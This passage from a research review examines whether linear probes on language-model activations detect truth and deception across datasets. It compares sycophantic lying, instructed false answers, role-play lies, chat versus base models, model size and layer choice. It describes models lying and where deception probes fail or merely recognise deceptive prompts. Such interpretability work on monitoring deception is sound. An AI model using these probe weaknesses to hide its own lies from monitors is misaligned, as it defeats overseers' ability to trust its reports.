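Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, and probes trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. However, a single probe trained on all of these statement types did well on each of them. That probe can't be detecting only literal truth, because it has to classify true statements as honest in one setting and as lies in another. It may be a compromise between unrelated directions, as any jointly trained probe can be.

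### Size compared with chat training

To see where the split between facts and sycophancy comes from, Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models. They trained probes on the first four kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lying:

| Model | AUROC, base version | AUROC, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters did not change the score in the base models and raised it by 0.03 in the chat models. Chat training lowered the score by 0.15 in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.12 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same drop. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the drop appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

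The choice of layer doesn't explain the drop, because the base models still did better when Ying and colleagues repeated the test across layers. In most models, transfer between facts and sycophancy peaked twice, once in the middle layers and once near the end. Affirmative and negated city statements showed a simpler progression.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation between truth directions could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That is plausible, but they did not test whether bringing the directions back together makes a chat model less sycophantic.

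### Lies that a prompt asks for

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested size more directly with four chat models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The three datasets contained deliberately false answers to factual questions, lies told while playing a role, and statements that contradicted what the model otherwise appeared to believe. Probes were almost perfect on the kind of lie they were trained on, but transfer between kinds was erratic. The table gives AUROCs:

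| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Role play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| False answers | Contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role play | False answers | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | False answers | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Role play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

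The six scores average between 0.53 and 0.58 in the three smaller models and 0.42 in the largest. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. But scores of 0.15 and 0.22 are far below chance, so the 27B model's directions for these pairs are partly reversed rather than unrelated.

It is also doubtful that these probes detect lies. In 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly false answers, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to deceive. The probes scored these answers as highly as real lies in both the 4B and the 27B model. They had probably learned to recognise prompts that ask for deception, and there is no reason for different kinds of prompts to share a truth direction.

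Choosing a different layer did not help. When Kumar moved each probe in the 12B and 27B models to the layer that worked best for the test data, average transfer fell slightly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared two depths in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Moving a logistic regression probe from 20 to 66 per cent of the model's depth raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on multiple-choice questions in a harmful context.

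*Caught in the Act* (2025) tested how accurately deception could be detected in Qwen2.5 models. Kumar reports its result as near-chance accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters and 80 to 90 per cent at 7 to 14 billion. Deception was therefore easier to detect in the larger models, but accuracy on one kind of lie doesn't show whether the directions for different kinds converge.

### General and specific directions in one model

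Ying and colleagues argue that a model has truth directions of many degrees of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement. A probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them. To separate the mixture, they repeatedly erased directions from the activations of the 70B chat model:

1. Train a probe on all kinds of truth and lying together, and scale its direction to length 1. Call it *v*.
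2. Remove that direction from every activation *h*, which leaves *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.
3. Train a new joint probe on what is left, and repeat. This gives a series of perpendicular general directions.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets, to remove what only some of them share.
5. Train a probe on each dataset alone, using what remains.

The first general direction was between 85 and 100 per cent accurate on every dataset, and the next few also worked on many datasets. The directions from the last step were accurate on their own dataset but near chance on most others.

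This procedure could give much the same result in a model with no shared truth feature. Suppose each of ten datasets has its own truth direction, unrelated to the others and equal in strength. The average of these directions works to some extent on all ten datasets. Removing it leaves each dataset's direction with 95 per cent of its length and a cosine of only −0.11 with each of the others, so a probe trained on one dataset after the removal still works on that dataset but fails on the others. The original transfer among the five kinds of truth is therefore better evidence of something shared than the erasure is.

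A second erasure experiment gives firmer evidence against a single truth direction. Ying and colleagues used a method called LEACE to remove everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. The retrained probes were still perfect on their own kind, whereas erasing a direction shared by all five kinds would have reduced every probe to chance. The probes now transferred to some kinds but not others.

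To summarise these patterns, they fitted a model that assigns a number of dimensions to each possible group of datasets. It assigned the most dimensions to groups of three to six datasets. The fit penalises a dimension equally whether one dataset uses it or six do, which favours shared dimensions over separate ones. They did not repeat the erasure experiments on models of other sizes, so there is no evidence on whether the balance between general and specific directions changes as models grow.

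### Which directions affect answers?

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions influence what a model outputs, using Llama 8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to the output of the feed-forward block at layer 15 and measured the change in

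log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5 per cent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. On the tenth of questions where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, the specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. Almost nothing changed where the model had preferred the wrong answer, so the specific directions did not correct its mistakes.

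One explanation is that the model uses specific directions, and the general direction is only their sum. Another is that the test favoured directions learned from facts. The general direction was trained partly on sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy hurt the answers even more than the general one did.

The second explanation fits earlier results better. The general direction that worked in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's interventions covered only affirmative and negated facts, not sycophancy. The steering experiment used one model and one layer, so it can't show whether general directions have more influence in larger models.

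### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

Many studies of truth directions instead label examples by whether the model's own answer to a question is correct, which can give very different results. If a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra and is given the statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney", its activations can reflect the conflict. If a model is asked for the capital and answers "Sydney", it may have learned the wrong fact, in which case its activations may look like those for a true statement, or the answer may be a guess.

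A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct can succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty. Signs of difficulty vary between tasks. A quiz question might contain an obscure name, while a mathematics problem might require a long calculation. The probe could therefore fail to transfer between tasks even if the model has a shared direction for the truth of statements.

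In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for correct answers transferred between tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Phi-4-mini. The seven tasks covered general knowledge, questions about a given passage, biology, simple arithmetic and longer mathematics problems. Each model wrote its own answers, and another language model marked them. The probes transferred between similar general-knowledge tasks but mostly failed to transfer between others.

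In Qwen, most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, but the pair from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two quiz-like datasets, had a cosine above 0.7. "Orthogonal" overstates this, because even a cosine of 0.3 would be well above chance in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. The ordinary cosine can also be low for probes that transfer well.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the activation's numbers as possible. For most pairs of tasks, the probes had less than 15 per cent of these numbers in common. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it appears, because a sparse probe may use any one of several numbers that carry the same information.

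The transfer failures are harder to dismiss. A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that seventh task, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions. On unseen tasks, the six-task probes classified 34 per cent of wrong answers as correct on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of cases. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, also found poor transfer for correct answers in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, even with probes that are not limited to a single direction.

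Neither study compares model sizes within a family. Azizian and colleagues found similar results at the last layer and 75 per cent of the way through the model. Ha and Vo measured this transfer at one middle layer.

### Training on many datasets

Training on several datasets works better when researchers supply the right and wrong answers themselves. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early large-scale test of this. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was 82 per cent accurate on that dataset but 54 per cent on eight others. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on the same eight to 69 per cent, although none of their tasks appeared in the training data. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since 10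 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

Liu and colleagues' difference-of-means probes were 70 per cent accurate in Llama-2-7B, 74 per cent in Llama-2-13B and 77 per cent in Mistral-7B. They see a clearer shared boundary between truth and falsehood in more advanced models. Size can't fully explain the differences, because the most accurate model, Mistral-7B, is smaller than Llama-2-13B. They did not compare layers; each probe combined attention outputs from selected places throughout the model.

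Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, extended this approach to a wider range of sizes. They trained probes either on TruthfulQA alone or on several datasets together, and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The jointly trained probes never saw the dataset they were tested on:

| Model | AUROC, TruthfulQA only | AUROC, several datasets |
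|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

This is the best evidence for a size trend beyond simple statements. Within each family, the jointly trained probe did better in the larger models. The jump between GPT-2 and the rest is harder to interpret, because every model below 1 billion parameters was a base model and every larger one had been trained to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of instruction training.

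Part of the improvement in Llama and Qwen may also come from clearer separation, since probes tested on TruthfulQA itself improved too. The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Cho and colleagues compared layers only to choose the best one for TruthfulQA. This was the last layer in GPT-2 and a layer 46 to 75 per cent of the way through each of the larger models.

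The contrast with Azizian and colleagues suggests that models represent the truth of supplied answers more uniformly than the correctness of their own answers. But the tasks also differ, and only Azizian and colleagues included mathematics. Testing both kinds of answers on the same questions and models would show how much this distinction matters.

### Rewording the same facts

A broad truth direction should also survive changes in wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them. Because they retrained the probes on the altered text, poor scores mean that truth has become harder to read, not that an old probe failed to transfer.

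Most changes lowered the scores, including for questions the model could answer correctly. Negation was an exception because probes retrained on negated statements worked as well as before. This supports the view that earlier failures on negation came from the probes' training data.

Haller and colleagues measured robustness by how fast the AUROC falls as perplexity rises. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so unusual wording has a high value. A more negative slope means less robustness. They compared linear probes with asking the model directly, on simple facts and on MMLU exam questions:

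| Llama model | Probe, simple facts | Probe, exam | Asking, simple facts | Asking, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.49 | −1.13 | −0.71 | −1.76 |
| 8B | −0.46 | −1.89 | −0.64 | −1.95 |
| 70B | −0.98 | −3.35 | −0.37 | −0.92 |

The 70B model is the least robust when measured with probes but the most robust when measured by its own answers. Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make the internal representation more brittle. The slopes of AUROC against perplexity can't establish this, because if a typing error raises perplexity less in a larger model, the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper slope.

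Another problem is that Haller and colleagues tested no layers across much of the middle of the 70B model. For all but the smallest model, they chose the best of six layers: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from the end and the last. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, layers 16 to 28 run from the middle to near the end. In the 70B model, which has 80, the same layers are only 20 to 35 per cent of the way through, and the next layer tested is at about 90 per cent. Ying and colleagues found the best transfer in a 70B Llama at layer 33, which falls in the untested range.
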